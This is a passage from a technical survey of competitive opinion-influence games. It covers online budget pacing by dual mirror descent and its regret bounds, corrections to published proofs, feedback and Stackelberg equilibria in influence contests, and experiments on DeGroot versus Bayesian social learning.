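For example, suppose each audience is one voter with a weight of 1, whose initial share for Red is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Red has half a unit per campaign. At a price of 0.2, it spends 1 unit on a voter who starts at 0.2 and nothing on a voter who starts at 0.8. This averages half a unit per campaign, which matches its budget, so 0.2 is the right price in the long run.

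An influencer that does not know the probabilities can learn the price. Bastopcu and colleagues use a method called dual mirror descent, which adjusts the price of the budget instead of adjusting the spending directly. Let α = B/K be Red's average budget per campaign and η a small step size. In each campaign, Red does the following:

1. It observes the audience and works out its spending from the current price.
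2. It spends this amount if it has enough money left, and otherwise spends nothing in this campaign.
3. It multiplies the price by e^(η × (planned spending − α)).

The price rises after Red plans to spend more than its average budget and falls after it plans to spend less. In the example, suppose Red starts with a price of 0.3 and a step size of 0.2. If the first voter starts at 0.2, Red spends 0.63 and the price rises to 0.308. If the next voter starts at 0.8, Red spends nothing and the price falls to 0.279. Over many campaigns the price drifts down toward 0.2, where the increases and decreases balance.

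### What it costs not to know the future

Regret here is the difference between what Red would earn on average if it knew all the audiences in advance and what it earns with the online method. The bound on regret has the form

c_1 ηK + c_2/η + c_3,

where c_1, c_2 and c_3 do not depend on K or η. The first term reflects the random movement of the price, since each update responds to one audience that may be unusual. The second reflects the time that a small step size needs to correct a wrong starting price, and the risk of running out of money early. With η proportional to 1/√K, both terms grow like √K, so the bound on average regret per campaign falls as 1/√K. The budget must grow in proportion to the number of campaigns, so that α stays the same.

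Lu, Balseiro and Mirrokni (2020) prove the bound in *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems* for a general problem in which requests arrive one at a time and a firm decides how much of a limited resource to use on each. Applied to Red, their proof has four steps.

1. Imagine that Red could buy extra budget at price θ and sell what it doesn't need. Let D(θ) be the most it could earn per campaign on average. This is at least as much as Red can earn with its real budget, because it doesn't have to trade.
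2. If θ_k is the price in campaign k, Red's expected payoff there is D(θ_k) minus θ_k times the amount by which it expects to underspend. This step requires the new audience to be independent of the past, because past audiences determined θ_k.
3. The amounts subtracted in step 2 add up to at most a multiple of √K. The price update is itself a no-regret method, and a fixed price of zero would make the sum zero.
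4. Red does not run out of money much before the end. Each update changes the logarithm of the price by η times the overspending, so Red's total overspending is the change in the logarithm so far, divided by η. The price cannot rise without limit, because at a very high price Red spends less than α. Total overspending is therefore at most a multiple of √K.

Lu and colleagues also cite an example in which every method has regret of at least a constant multiple of √K, even if it knows the probabilities. A √K rate is therefore the best possible for allocation problems in general, though regret can grow as slowly as log K under stronger assumptions.

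The constants in the influencers' version are too small because Bastopcu and colleagues treat b̄, the most an influencer can spend on one person, as the limit for a whole campaign, which is nb̄. Correcting this does not change the rate. Even with the smaller constants, the guarantee is weak for contests of realistic length. With four people, b̄ = 1, an average budget of 0.6 and 100 campaigns, the bound on average regret is about 7.4 per campaign, although each audience has only 4 units of opinion to win.

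The method does much better than this in simulation. Bastopcu and colleagues simulated one influencer and audiences of four people, each with an initial share between 0.1 and 0.9. Talking times were equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. As the number of campaigns rose from 2 to 100, average regret fell toward zero for average budgets of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. It fell most slowly for the smallest budget, which they attribute to an influencer with less money having to choose more carefully whom to spend it on.

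### Two or more influencers

If Blue also competes, Red's best response at a given price depends on what Blue spends on each person. The two choose at the same time, so Red has to predict Blue's spending. Bastopcu and colleagues assume that each influencer knows its rival uses the same method. Each can then infer what the rival spent from the payoffs of past campaigns, and use this to work out the rival's next move. In effect, they play the equilibrium of a one-campaign game in which each influencer's spending is charged at its current price.

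The theorem for two influencers states that they reach an ε-Nash equilibrium of the offline game, with ε proportional to 1/√K. This means that neither influencer could gain more than ε per campaign by changing its plan while its rival's spending stays the same.

Red's and Blue's average payoffs then approach those of the offline equilibrium, because the game is constant-sum. Red's offline equilibrium plan earns at least its equilibrium payoff against anything Blue does. If Red could gain at most ε by changing plans, it must earn at most ε less than that payoff. The same is true of Blue, and the two payoffs have a fixed total, so neither can earn more than ε above its equilibrium payoff.

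The simulation with two influencers was consistent with this result. The average difference between online and offline payoffs shrank toward zero as the number of campaigns rose from 10 to 60. The average budgets were 0.7 and 0.5, initial shares were equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and talking times were 2, 4, 6 or 8.

With three or more influencers, payoffs reveal only the rivals' combined spending. The theorem for this case requires each influencer to know much more, including every rival's starting price. Bastopcu and colleagues therefore propose an alternative with a central authority that collects the prices and reports them. If Θ is the sum of all m prices, influencer j spends

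((m − 1)ρ_i/Θ) × (1 − (m − 1)θ_j/Θ) − x_ij

on individual i. The derivation is the same as for the equilibrium formula.

| Setting | What influencer j must know, besides the influence weights |
|---|---|
| One influencer | Its own initial shares and budget |
| Two influencers | Both sides' initial shares and budgets, and that the rival uses the same method |
| Three or more, without an authority | Everyone's initial shares, budgets and starting prices, and that all use the same method |
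| Three or more, with an authority | Its own initial shares, budget and price, and the sum of all prices |

The authority needs honest reports. Bastopcu and colleagues do not examine whether an influencer could gain by misreporting its remaining budget or its price.

### A gap in the proof

The proof for two influencers applies the single-influencer bound to Red and treats Blue's spending as part of Red's environment. Bastopcu and colleagues acknowledge that Blue's spending could be arbitrary, even adversarial, but argue that Red's payoff functions then come from a distribution with infinitely many possible values, for which the bound still holds.

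Lu and colleagues say they see no reason why infinitely many values should cause trouble, but they still assume independent draws. Blue's spending depends on its current price, which depends on earlier audiences and on what both influencers spent on them. Step 2 of the proof then fails, because the history that determined Red's price also affects Red's next payoff function.

Without independence, no method can guarantee small regret. Suppose each audience is one evenly split voter and Red's budget averages half a unit per campaign. Blue spends nothing in the first half of the campaigns, then either nothing or 7.5 units per voter in the second half. If Blue keeps spending nothing, Red should spend half a unit in every campaign. If Blue spends 7.5 units, Red should spend its whole budget in the first half. Red can't tell during the first half which will happen, so in at least one of the two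 cases its regret is proportional to the number of campaigns.

*The Best of Many Worlds* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020) analyzes the same algorithm when an adversary chooses the requests, possibly in reaction to earlier decisions. It proves that the algorithm earns at least a fixed fraction of the best result in hindsight, minus a term that grows like √K. The fraction is the average budget divided by the most that the influencer could spend in one campaign. With four people, b̄ = 1 and an average budget of 0.5, the guarantee is one eighth of the best possible gain from spending, minus that term, which is far weaker than an approximate equilibrium.

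Balseiro and colleagues also show that regret stays close to √K in some environments between these extremes, such as when conditions repeat in short cycles or an adversary corrupts only a few requests. A rival that keeps adapting may not fit any of these cases. The abstract of the 2025 journal version by Bastopcu and colleagues repeats the claim for two influencers without adding a condition on how the rival behaves.

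*Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) studies bidders with budgets in repeated second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A single bidder in an independent environment can have small regret. But if all bidders adapt at once, no efficient method can guarantee small regret for all of them, unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy. In simulations with three bidders, common methods, including dual mirror descent, cycled, and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

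Other results on auctions are positive. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) identifies conditions under which buyers who adjust only to their own spending approach an approximate equilibrium. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur that a similar method can converge if the bidders jointly satisfy a strong monotonicity condition.

### Repairing the result

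Influence games with the share rule have a monotonicity property of this kind, and it leads to a proof of the 1/√K rate. Suppose the influencers play the one-campaign equilibrium at prices θ_1, …, θ_m and spend s_1, …, s_m in total. At other prices θ′_1, …, θ′_m, they would spend s′_1, …, s′_m on the same audience. Each influencer's spending is a best response at its own price. Adding up these best-response conditions, as in Rosen's uniqueness proof, gives

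the sum over j of (θ_j − θ′_j)(s_j − s′_j) ≤ 0.

Higher prices therefore go with lower spending overall, however many influencers there are.

Because of the inequality, each update on average moves the prices closer to those at which everyone's expected spending equals their average budget, apart from random noise. With η proportional to 1/√K, the squared price errors over all K campaigns add up to at most a constant multiple of √K.

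An influencer's regret against its rivals' actual spending then has two parts. The first comes from using slightly wrong prices. Each adds regret proportional to the square of its error, because small changes around an optimum have no first-order effect, and the total is at most a multiple of √K. The second part comes from spending too much or too little of the budget overall, and step 4 of the original proof limits it in the same way. Expected average regret therefore falls as 1/√K for any number of influencers, provided that the limits on spending per person do not bind and nobody starts entirely on one side.

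This corrects the claim about the offline game, where a rival's spending stays the same when Red changes its plan. In the online game, Blue predicts Red's next move from Red's past spending, so Red might be able to mislead Blue by spending differently. The theorem's definition of equilibrium does not count any gain from doing so.

A simpler rule removes this problem when budgets are large enough. Let μ_j be the expected sum of influencer j's initial shares in one audience, and α_j its average budget. In each campaign, j spends

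ρ_ik (μ_j + α_j)/n − x_ij(k)

on individual i until its money runs out. This is the offline formula with the average audience in place of the actual ones. If Blue follows it, Blue's spending depends only on the audience, and nothing Red does can change it. Blue's total support is proportional to the influence weights, so Red does best by keeping its own support proportional to them too, which the same rule achieves.

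The actual audiences differ from the average by chance, so each influencer's total spending under the rule differs from its budget by an amount of order √K. Red can therefore gain at most an amount of order 1/√K per campaign by doing anything else, including reacting to what it observes. The same reasoning works for any number of influencers. They need no authority and no knowledge of their rivals. Each must know its average initial support, or estimate it from earlier audiences if it doesn't know the probabilities.

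### A condition that never holds

The simple rule and the authority's formula both fail if they give negative amounts. Bastopcu and colleagues state a condition that is supposed to rule this out for the authority's formula. Part of it requires, for every influencer j and every individual i,

n/α_j + 1 ≤ (ρ_i/(mb̄)) × (1 − 1/(mb̄)).

No contest can satisfy this condition. The left side is always above 1. The right side is at most ρ_i/4, because a product of the form x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4. The influence weights average 1, so at least one person has a weight of 1 or less, and for that person the right side is at most 1/4.

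The formula is no longer guaranteed to give only positive amounts, though it still does when budgets are large and influence weights are similar. In the simulations, people with little influence often fall outside the formula's range. Every simulation with more than one influencer uses the same four-person network, whose long-run weights are about 0.39, 1.55, 1.42 and 0.65.

### Simulations with three or more influencers

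In the simulation with three influencers, Bastopcu and colleagues compared the offline equilibrium with two online methods. The influencers' average budgets were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and each person's starting shares for them were equally likely to be (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) or (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With partial information, influencers used the authority's formula. With full information, they started from that formula and then applied best responses repeatedly until their spending stopped changing. If it kept oscillating, the researchers picked one of the allocations arbitrarily. Both methods came close to the offline payoffs, and full information did better as the number of campaigns grew.

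The last simulation had 100 campaigns, a talking time of 5 and a limit of 1 unit per person. Influencer 1 had a total budget of 50, and its initial share of each person's opinion was 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, with equal probability. It faced two to eight identical rivals, who split the rest of each person's initial opinion equally and had a combined budget R of 50 to 600. Influencer 1's payoff fell as R rose but hardly changed with the number of rivals.

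The equilibrium formula explains why. Influencer 1 has about 100 units of initial support among the 400 individuals, so its total support is 150. Its share of opinion should therefore be

150/(450 + R).

The number of rivals does not appear in the formula. If one rival splits into several smaller ones with the same combined budget and initial support, their combined spending on each person stays the same. The formula gives influencer 1 a payoff of 1.2 per campaign when R is 50 and 0.57 when R is 600.

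These figures are approximate because the formula gives some negative spending amounts. When R is 50, nobody should spend on the two least influential people. Solving the game again for the other two raises influencer 1's payoff to about 1.25, still the same for any number of rivals. When R is 600, the number of rivals matters slightly. Two rivals would each want to spend more than the limit of 1 on the most influential people, so the limit helps influencer 1 a little. Eight rivals with the same combined budget would each stay below the limit.

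Surprisingly, partial information did better than full information when there were seven or nine influencers in total. Bastopcu and colleagues suggest that their method may not make full use of the extra information. The repeated best responses are a likely cause. In a contest among m equal influencers with fixed prices, a round of simultaneous best responses multiplies a small shared error by 1 − m/2, the same factor as for Nadav's identical bidders. With three influencers the factor is −0.5 and the error shrinks, but with seven it is −2.5 and the error grows. When the error grows, influencers who start near the equilibrium can move away from it by responding to one another, while those who use the authority's formula without responding further stay close.

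## Influencers who respond to current opinion, 2020 to 2026

If every campaign reaches the same voters and a party polls them each time, its best choice depends on each voter's current opinion, how much money each party has left, and how its rivals will respond to later polls.

A feedback equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in feedback strategies. The strategies are still an equilibrium at the start of every campaign, whatever the opinions and remaining budgets, even if these could arise only by mistake.

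### Working backward from the last campaign

The standard way to find a feedback equilibrium is backward induction, which starts with the last campaign. For every combination of opinions and budgets possible at that point, one finds the equilibrium and records each influencer's payoff. The campaign before it then becomes a one-campaign game, in which an influencer's payoff is what it earns in that campaign plus the recorded payoff for the opinions and budgets that result. One repeats this step back to the first campaign.

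Under the share rule, the last campaign is easy to solve if the formula for equilibrium spending gives no negative amounts, because the payoff then depends only on the remaining budgets and each influencer's total support. Otherwise, the payoff also depends on how support is spread among individuals. Earlier campaigns can lead to either case, so backward induction has to cover both.

With two influencers and 100 individuals, a situation consists of 100 opinion shares and 2 budgets. If each of these 102 numbers can take just ten values, there are 10^102 situations. The task is much smaller if opinions respond linearly to spending and payoffs are quadratic, because the recorded payoffs are then quadratic too and a computer needs only their coefficients, about 5,400 in total. Etesami points out, however, that the share rule's jumps in opinion are not linear and its payoffs are not quadratic.

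### Replanning before every campaign

Nobody appears to have published a feedback solution of the share-rule game with lasting opinions and fixed budgets. Etesami suggests it for future work. Bastopcu and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing new opinions for each campaign, and the review of competitive influence games in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* lists no such solution.

For two influencers whose payoffs are total opinion, however, a short argument gives one. Before each campaign, both influencers compute the open-loop equilibrium for the remaining campaigns from current opinions and budgets. They carry out only the first part of this plan before replanning. Etesami's theorem guarantees that such a plan exists in every situation.

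This rule is a feedback equilibrium. Let V be Red's payoff under the current plan, and suppose Red departs from the plan in this campaign only. Because the game is constant-sum, Blue's old plan would still hold Red to at most V, whatever Red did. Blue can still carry out the rest of that plan, and when it replans, it chooses the plan that limits Red's remaining payoff the most, so Red still earns at most V. The same argument holds for Blue. Applying it to each campaign in turn, starting with the last, shows that neither influencer can gain by departing from the rule at any point.

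Suppose a voter evenly split between the parties hears three campaigns, and the voter's opinion after each one counts equally. Each party has 1.5 units to spend, but Blue mistakenly spends nothing in the first campaign.

| Spending | First campaign | Second campaign | Third campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, each party | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Red, replanning | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Blue, replanning after its mistake | 0 | 1.14 | 0.36 |

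Red's share is 0.70 after the first campaign and 0.46 after each of the other two. Red holds back money in the second campaign because Blue is about to dilute whatever Red buys there. If Red kept to its original plan, its last two shares would add up to 0.915 rather than 0.920.

The argument does not extend to three or more influencers. If Red departs from the plan, Blue and Green each replan in their own interest, and their new plans may leave Red better off than their old ones would have.

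### A new target in every period

In Mandel and Venel's *Dynamic competition over social networks* (2020), Red and Blue simultaneously choose one person each to target in every period, instead of spending a budget. Opinions run from −1 (full support for Blue) to 1 (full support for Red). Everyone averages the opinions they hear, as in DeGroot's model, but a targeted person i also listens to the influencer, giving a weight of ν_i to the network average, λ to Red's opinion of 1 if Red chose them, and μ to Blue's opinion of −1 if Blue did. These weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Red wants to raise the average opinion over all people and periods, and Blue wants to lower it.

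A game with a fixed number of periods has at least a mixed equilibrium, but finding it can be impractical, because 10 people and 10 periods allow 10^20 sequences of targets. Mandel and Venel concentrate on long games and ask whether they have a uniform value. A number v is the uniform value if, for any small ε, Red has a strategy that keeps the average opinion above v − ε in every sufficiently long game, and Blue has one that keeps it below v + ε. Neither player has to know when the game will end.

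If the network is primitive, meaning that after some number of periods everyone's opinion draws on everyone else's, a uniform value exists whatever the influencers can observe, and it is the same for all starting opinions. The proof compares two copies of the network that start with different opinions but have the same sequence of targets. After enough periods, everyone's opinion comes partly from the influencers, whose opinions are identical in both copies. The largest difference between the copies therefore shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each block of periods, and its effect on the average over a long game becomes negligible. So Red can take a strategy that works well in one long game and restart it repeatedly from whatever opinions it finds.

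The network has to be primitive because the influencers can change targets. If two people only copy each other, they swap opinions every period. Two influencers who switch between them together each period can keep influencing one of the opinions and never affect the other.

A long-run average is also unaffected by any finite number of bad choices, so a strategy can be nearly optimal by this measure and still respond badly to current opinion. This matters for a party that has only until election day to influence voters.

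### Undoing the rival's work or spreading one's own

An influencer that can see its rival's past targets may have to compromise between countering the opinion its rival has just planted and targeting whoever will spread its own opinion furthest. Mandel and Venel doubt that a general formula for the best compromise exists, but they solve cases at both extremes.

In one kind of symmetric network, each person gives some weight to the average opinion and the rest to one particular person, a different one for each person. If the influencers are equally strong, and a targeted person gives the influencer at least as much weight as they give the network, each influencer should target the person who listens to the rival's previous target. Starting from neutral opinions, this guarantees Red an average opinion of at least 0 and Blue an average of at most 0. When Red plays this way, at most one person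 leans toward Blue at any time, and Red intercepts that person's influence by next targeting whoever listens to them.

The same rule can fail in a slightly different network. Suppose three neutral people form a ring, each averages their own opinion with that of the person before them, and anyone targeted ignores the others. Red first targets person 1 and Blue targets person 2, so the opinions are 1, −1 and 0. Blue then follows the rule and targets person 2 again, because person 2 listens to person 1. If Red targets person 3, the opinions become 0.5, −1 and 1, for a total of 0.5 in Red's favor. If Red chooses its first target at random, it gets this position a third of the time and can keep the total at 0 otherwise.

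The opposite extreme is a star, in which everyone listens only to the center and the center listens to everyone. Two equally strong influencers should both target the center in every period, whatever current opinions are. Neither gains from observing the other, so the plan is the same with or without polls. In the symmetric networks, by contrast, a pure equilibrium requires observation. With at least three people and three periods, and some weight on the particular person, a rival can always exploit an influencer who commits to a fixed sequence of targets.

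Mandel and Venel used a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate plans by combining and altering them, to see how often changing targets helps. They searched random networks for a sequence of targets that would beat every rival who targets the same person throughout. In games of ten periods, the algorithm found one in 18 of 20 runs on sparse networks of 10 people, but in only 4 of 20 on dense networks of 50. These counts are lower bounds because the search can miss successful sequences, so they do not show that changing targets is rarely useful in large networks.

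### When each message has little effect

If influencers have only a small effect on the people they target, the long game reduces to a one-shot game. This follows from tracing an opinion backward from the person who holds it to the person it came from, and so on until the trail reaches an influencer. When influencers are weak, the trail usually passes through many people first, so its chance of being at person i at a given time is close to χ_i, the weight of i's starting opinion in the consensus people would reach on their own.

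In the one-shot game, each influencer chooses a target, possibly at random. If Red chooses i and Blue chooses a different person k, they capture trails at rates of

χ_i λ/(λ + ν_i) for Red and χ_k μ/(μ + ν_k) for Blue.

If both influencers choose the same person, both denominators become λ + μ + ν_i. Red's payoff is its expected captures divided by the two influencers' combined expected captures. If w is Red's equilibrium payoff, the average opinion in the long game is about 2w − 1, and each influencer can repeat its one-shot strategy in every period. Mandel and Venel state this limit as an equality, but their proof establishes only an approximation because each increase in accuracy requires weaker influence.

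They conclude that if everyone is equally easy to influence and one person alone has the largest χ_i, two equally strong influencers should both target that person. The formulas show that the influencers need not be equally strong, because when λ and μ are both small, each does best by choosing the person with the largest χ_i/ν_i, whoever the rival chooses. Ann, Ben and Cal have consensus weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. If they are equally easy to influence and Red is twice as strong as Blue, Red gets two thirds of the opinion when both target Ben. If Blue moved to Ann, its share would fall from a third to a quarter.

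In the one-time targeting game, Blue avoided Red because Red's influence overwhelmed its own. When both have weak influence, Red's presence barely reduces what Blue can add to Ben's opinion. These results come from a model that leaves out budgets. Each influencer gets one target per period and cannot save money for a better moment or divide it among several people.

### Looking one step ahead

Gentil and Bhaya (2026), in *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, let influencers respond to everyone's current opinion, but only with the next period in mind. Influencer j chooses a single number u_j, its effort, which may be positive or negative. One unit of effort moves individual i's opinion by h_ij. Let z_i be what i's next opinion would be if no influencer acted, and g_ij the opinion that influencer j wants i to have. Influencer j minimizes

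the sum over i of (z_i + h_i1 u_1 + … + h_im u_m − g_ij)² + γ_j u_j².

The squared differences measure how far the next opinions will be from the influencer's goal. The last term penalizes effort, and γ_j is positive. There is no fixed budget, so effort in one period does not reduce the effort available in the next. A rival's effort also does not dilute an influencer's own, whereas a rival's spending does under the share rule.

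This is an exact potential game, like the contest with whole-unit budgets. Let t_i be the combined push on individual i, which is h_i1 u_1 + … + h_im u_m, and let r_j be the sum over i of h_ij(g_ij − z_i). The potential is

the sum over i of t_i² + the sum over j of γ_j u_j² − 2 × the sum over j of r_j u_j.

The potential changes with u_j at exactly the same rate as influencer j's cost. The rivals can have completely different goals, because the goals appear only in the last term. Every γ_j is positive, so the potential is strictly convex. It therefore has one minimum, and the game has one equilibrium.

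Setting the rates of change to zero gives a linear system. Let c_jl be the sum over i of h_ij h_il, which measures how much the reach of influencers j and l overlaps. For each j,

(c_jj + γ_j) u_j + the sum over the other influencers l of c_jl u_l = r_j.

Suppose a voter's next opinion will be 0.5 if neither influencer acts. Red wants it to be 1 and Blue wants it to be 0. With h = γ = 1 for both, the system is 2u_R + u_B = 0.5 and u_R + 2u_B = −0.5. Red pushes up by 0.5 and Blue pushes down by 0.5, so the opinion stays at 0.5. Each has a cost of 0.5, half of it for effort, compared with 0.25 if neither had acted.

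### The cost of not coordinating

Gentil and Bhaya compare the influencers' total cost in equilibrium with the lowest total they could reach by coordinating, over one period and from the same starting opinions. The difference is the welfare loss. In their example with three people and two influencers, the total is 1.576 in equilibrium and 1.349 with coordination, so competition raises the cost by 16.8%.

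Little of this loss comes from wasted effort. Influencer 1 wants the three people's opinions to be (1, 0, 0), and influencer 2 wants (0, 0, 1). Both want the second person's opinion to be 0, yet it settles at 0.53. Each influencer's push affects all three people, so lowering the second person's opinion also lowers the one the influencer wants to raise. If the influencers coordinated for one period, both would push downward, the second person's opinion would fall to 0.34, and both would have lower costs.

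Disagreement about a less influential person can do more damage than disagreement about a more influential one. In another experiment, the influencers agreed about everyone except one person at a time. The second person had the largest weight in the consensus, 0.43 compared with 0.24 for the first. But the same disagreement about the first person moved the final opinions further and caused a larger welfare loss, 0.201 compared with 0.179. The influencers' reach matters as well as the network, whereas in the share-rule contest each person's value depends only on the influence weights.

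### Adjusting while opinions move

Influencers might reach the equilibrium by responding to one another instead of solving the linear system. If opinions stay fixed and the influencers adjust one at a time, they always converge, because every adjustment lowers the potential. If they adjust simultaneously, two influencers always converge, but three or more may overshoot.

In one example, three influencers each move all three people's opinions by one unit per unit of effort. When they all adjust at once, each corrects for the combined error of the other two, so an error they share is multiplied by −6/(3 + γ) each round, where γ is the penalty on effort. A higher penalty makes their responses smaller, and they converge only if γ is above 3.

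The requirement is stricter if the influencers adjust simultaneously, only once per period, and opinions change between adjustments. In the same example, γ must then exceed 7.5. At γ = 6, the influencers' efforts would settle if opinions were fixed, but when opinions change, both efforts and opinions swing more and more widely. Gentil and Bhaya also construct a case with the opposite result, where changing opinions stabilize adjustments that would otherwise diverge. A test with fixed opinions therefore does not establish whether a contest with changing opinions would settle. In the three-influencer example, adjustment is stable for every positive γ if the influencers take turns.

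Even influencers who play the exact equilibrium in every period can make opinions unstable. Deviations from the resting point die out if the spectral radius of the matrix that carries opinions from one period to the next is below 1, and can grow if it is above 1. If opinions would settle without influencers, they also settle with them when effort is costly enough. The same is true of a connected network that mixes opinions without attachment to starting views, provided that positive effort never lowers anyone's opinion and at least one influencer has some reach.

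A network in which influence alternates between two groups can behave differently. In Gentil and Bhaya's example, persons 1 and 2 listen only to person 3, who gives 90% of the weight to person 1 and 10% to person 2. A single influencer moves person 2 by 10 and person 3 by 5 per unit of effort. When persons 1 and 2 are above the target and person 3 is below it, the influencer reacts mainly to person 2 and pushes down. This moves person 3 further from the target, and persons 1 and 2 copy person 3 in the next period. The swings grow for every positive γ, but only slowly when effort is costly.

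All these results concern influencers without foresight. Suppose a voter at 0 keeps any opinion they acquire, and one influencer with h = γ = 1 wants the opinion to be 1. If the influencer looks only one step ahead, it pushes by 0.5 and then by 0.25, for a total cost of 0.625 over two periods. An influencer that planned both periods would push by 0.6 and then by 0.2, for a total cost of 0.6, because the first push also helps in the second period. Gentil and Bhaya therefore distinguish their equilibrium from one in which players anticipate future responses.

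### A leader and a follower who look further ahead

*The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (Bayiz, Amini and colleagues, 2025) keeps quadratic costs but lets the players plan several rounds ahead. An adversary wants to move opinions to a target, and a defender wants to keep them where they started. In each round the defender sees the adversary's message before replying, which makes this a Stackelberg game.

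Each message is a point in a two-dimensional space of opinions, and people are more likely to see messages close to their own views. They pass on what they see, and exposure to one side's message cancels exposure to the other's. Each person's opinion then moves toward the message that dominated, by an amount that depends on the strength of exposure. People keep some attachment to their starting opinions. They also talk more to those who have become similar to them, so the network changes.

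An exact feedback equilibrium would require a rule for thousands of changing opinions. Bayiz and colleagues approximate it as follows:

1. They group people with similar opinions into clusters, and split or merge the clusters as opinions change.
2. They predict the clusters' path over the next few rounds and replace the true dynamics with a linear approximation around it.
3. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, backward induction gives each player a rule that sets its message from the clusters' positions. Each player assumes that its opponent reasons one level less deeply, and they repeat the calculation for up to ten levels.
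4. The players use these rules for a short time, observe the actual opinions, and calculate again.

The resulting strategies respond to current opinion only approximately, and only near the predicted path. Bayiz and colleagues give no bound on how much a player could gain by using a different strategy.

They ran the method on an artificial network of 3,000 people and a Facebook network of 4,038, varying how strongly people preferred others like themselves. The adversary did best when this preference was at an intermediate level. It did poorly when people talked almost exclusively to those with very similar views, because its messages could not travel far, and also when everyone talked to everyone about equally. In the artificial network, moderate increases in mixing let the adversary capture part of the population and then most of it, but further mixing brought opinions back toward where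 they had started.

A platform that encourages people to hear more varied views could therefore help or hurt an adversary, depending on how mixed the network already is. The size of the adversary's success is harder to interpret, because the defender's penalty for extreme messages was four times the adversary's. In the Facebook network, the starting opinions were positions that a graph-drawing algorithm assigned based on people's friendships, rather than measured views.

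### When popularity determines reach

On social media, an influencer who wins approval may also gain a larger audience. *Competition of Influencers* (Galante, Garetto and Leonardi, 2024) models this effect, representing opinions as numbers between 0 and 1. An influencer's posts are more likely to reach people who already hold similar views, and those people then move toward the opinion in the post. Each person's opinion also tends to return toward a fixed prejudice.

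The first case has a single influencer who wants everyone to reach opinion 1 and can affect only people within 0.1 of the opinion in each post. With only two groups of people, a computer can track every combination of their positions and find the best sequence of posts. When one group starts near 0 and the other near 1, a greedy influencer, who chooses each post for its immediate effect, does worse than one who plans ahead. The better plan first brings the groups together, even if the group near 1 temporarily moves away from it, and then leads both toward 1.

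Galante and colleagues build this pattern into the rules of a game between two influencers. Each begins with a milder opinion and later switches to its true target, 0 or 1. Each chooses only how many of its N posts express the milder opinion, so a computer can check all (N + 1)² combinations for pure equilibria. With five posts and two equal groups, the influencers spend longer on the milder opinion when people are harder to influence. If one influencer starts with an advantage, its rival usually spends longer on the milder opinion, and for some settings no pure equilibrium exists.

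In the version with popularity, approval of each post raises the influencer's popularity, and a more popular influencer loses less reach with distance. When popularity grows slowly, the population remains divided into two camps. When it grows quickly, the influencer that the initial opinions favor becomes more and more visible, and Galante and colleagues conclude that it eventually attracts virtually everyone. Their evidence is two scenarios of ten posts each.

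In this model, popularity responds to opinion, but both influencers fix their switching times at the start and cannot return to a milder opinion if their audience shrinks. Their strategies are therefore open-loop, meaning that they do not respond to opinion as it changes, so the equilibria do not show whether a less popular influencer could recover by changing strategy.

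## Experiments that bear on the assumptions, 2007 to 2026

The equilibria of influence games depend on how people respond to their friends and to advertising. Researchers have tested many of these responses in experiments, though usually to answer other questions.

### Averaging friends' opinions

The main alternative to DeGroot averaging is Bayesian learning, in which people infer the evidence behind each opinion they hear. If Ann tells Ben something and Ben repeats it to her, a Bayesian Ann recognizes her own information and ignores it, whereas under DeGroot averaging she counts it again.

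*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) compared Bayesian and DeGroot learning in experiments with 665 Indian villagers and 350 students in Mexico City. The researchers placed seven people at a time in a network and gave each a private clue about which of two possibilities was true. Everyone guessed, saw their neighbors' guesses, and guessed again over several rounds. In this setting, a DeGroot player follows the majority.

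The clearest test involves groups whose members have more links with one another than with outsiders. Once DeGroot players in such a group agree, they never change their minds, even if they are wrong. Villagers in this position kept a wrong guess in 94.6% of the cases where a Bayesian would have switched, while students did so in 30.3%. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10% of the villagers (standard error 13 percentage points) and 50% of the students (standard error 18) were Bayesian, so there may have been no Bayesians among the villagers.

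The villagers' behavior supports DeGroot's model, but they could report only a guess, not how confident they were, and this restriction matters for influence games. Suppose three friends all adopt the majority view among them, and treat Red's opinion share x as the chance that each friend independently starts on Red's side. All three then end up on Red's side with probability 3x² − 2x³. If Red spends equally on the three under the share rule, the return on each extra unit of spending rises until x reaches a quarter and then falls. Red's payoff is therefore no longer concave, so Rosen's theorem does not guarantee a pure equilibrium.

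Some evidence also supports averaging when people can exchange exact numbers. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe an experiment by Corazzini and colleagues in which four people in a network tried to estimate the average of their initial signals. The participants' final answers showed the double counting that DeGroot's model predicts. But Choi, Gale and Kariv found behavior consistent with Bayesian learning in networks of three people.

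*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) tests double counting in another way. People guessed in turn after seeing some of the earlier guesses, which are more likely to repeat the same early information in a dense network. Among the last 8 of 40 people, learning from others improved accuracy by 8.73 percentage points in sparse networks but only 4.12 in dense ones, as one would expect if people fail to allow for this repetition.

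People may avoid double counting if they know where information came from. *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) describes a treasure hunt in which 563 Harvard undergraduates spent three days looking for a prize on campus. Mobius, Phan and Szeidl used the hunt to compare DeGroot averaging with "tagging", in which people pass on the source of each clue. Tagging fitted the data better, and clues traveled no more than two steps from their source. Influence weights that count long chains of contacts may therefore exaggerate the importance of central people, at least for factual information.

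### Competing messages

*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) reports experiments on what happens when people hear both sides of an issue. A frame is a way of presenting an issue, such as describing limits on urban growth as protection for green space. Earlier experiments usually showed people one frame or none, which could exaggerate the frame's effect, according to a summary on adambrown.info. Chong and Druckman prepared a strong and a weak frame for each side and randomly assigned people to different combinations.

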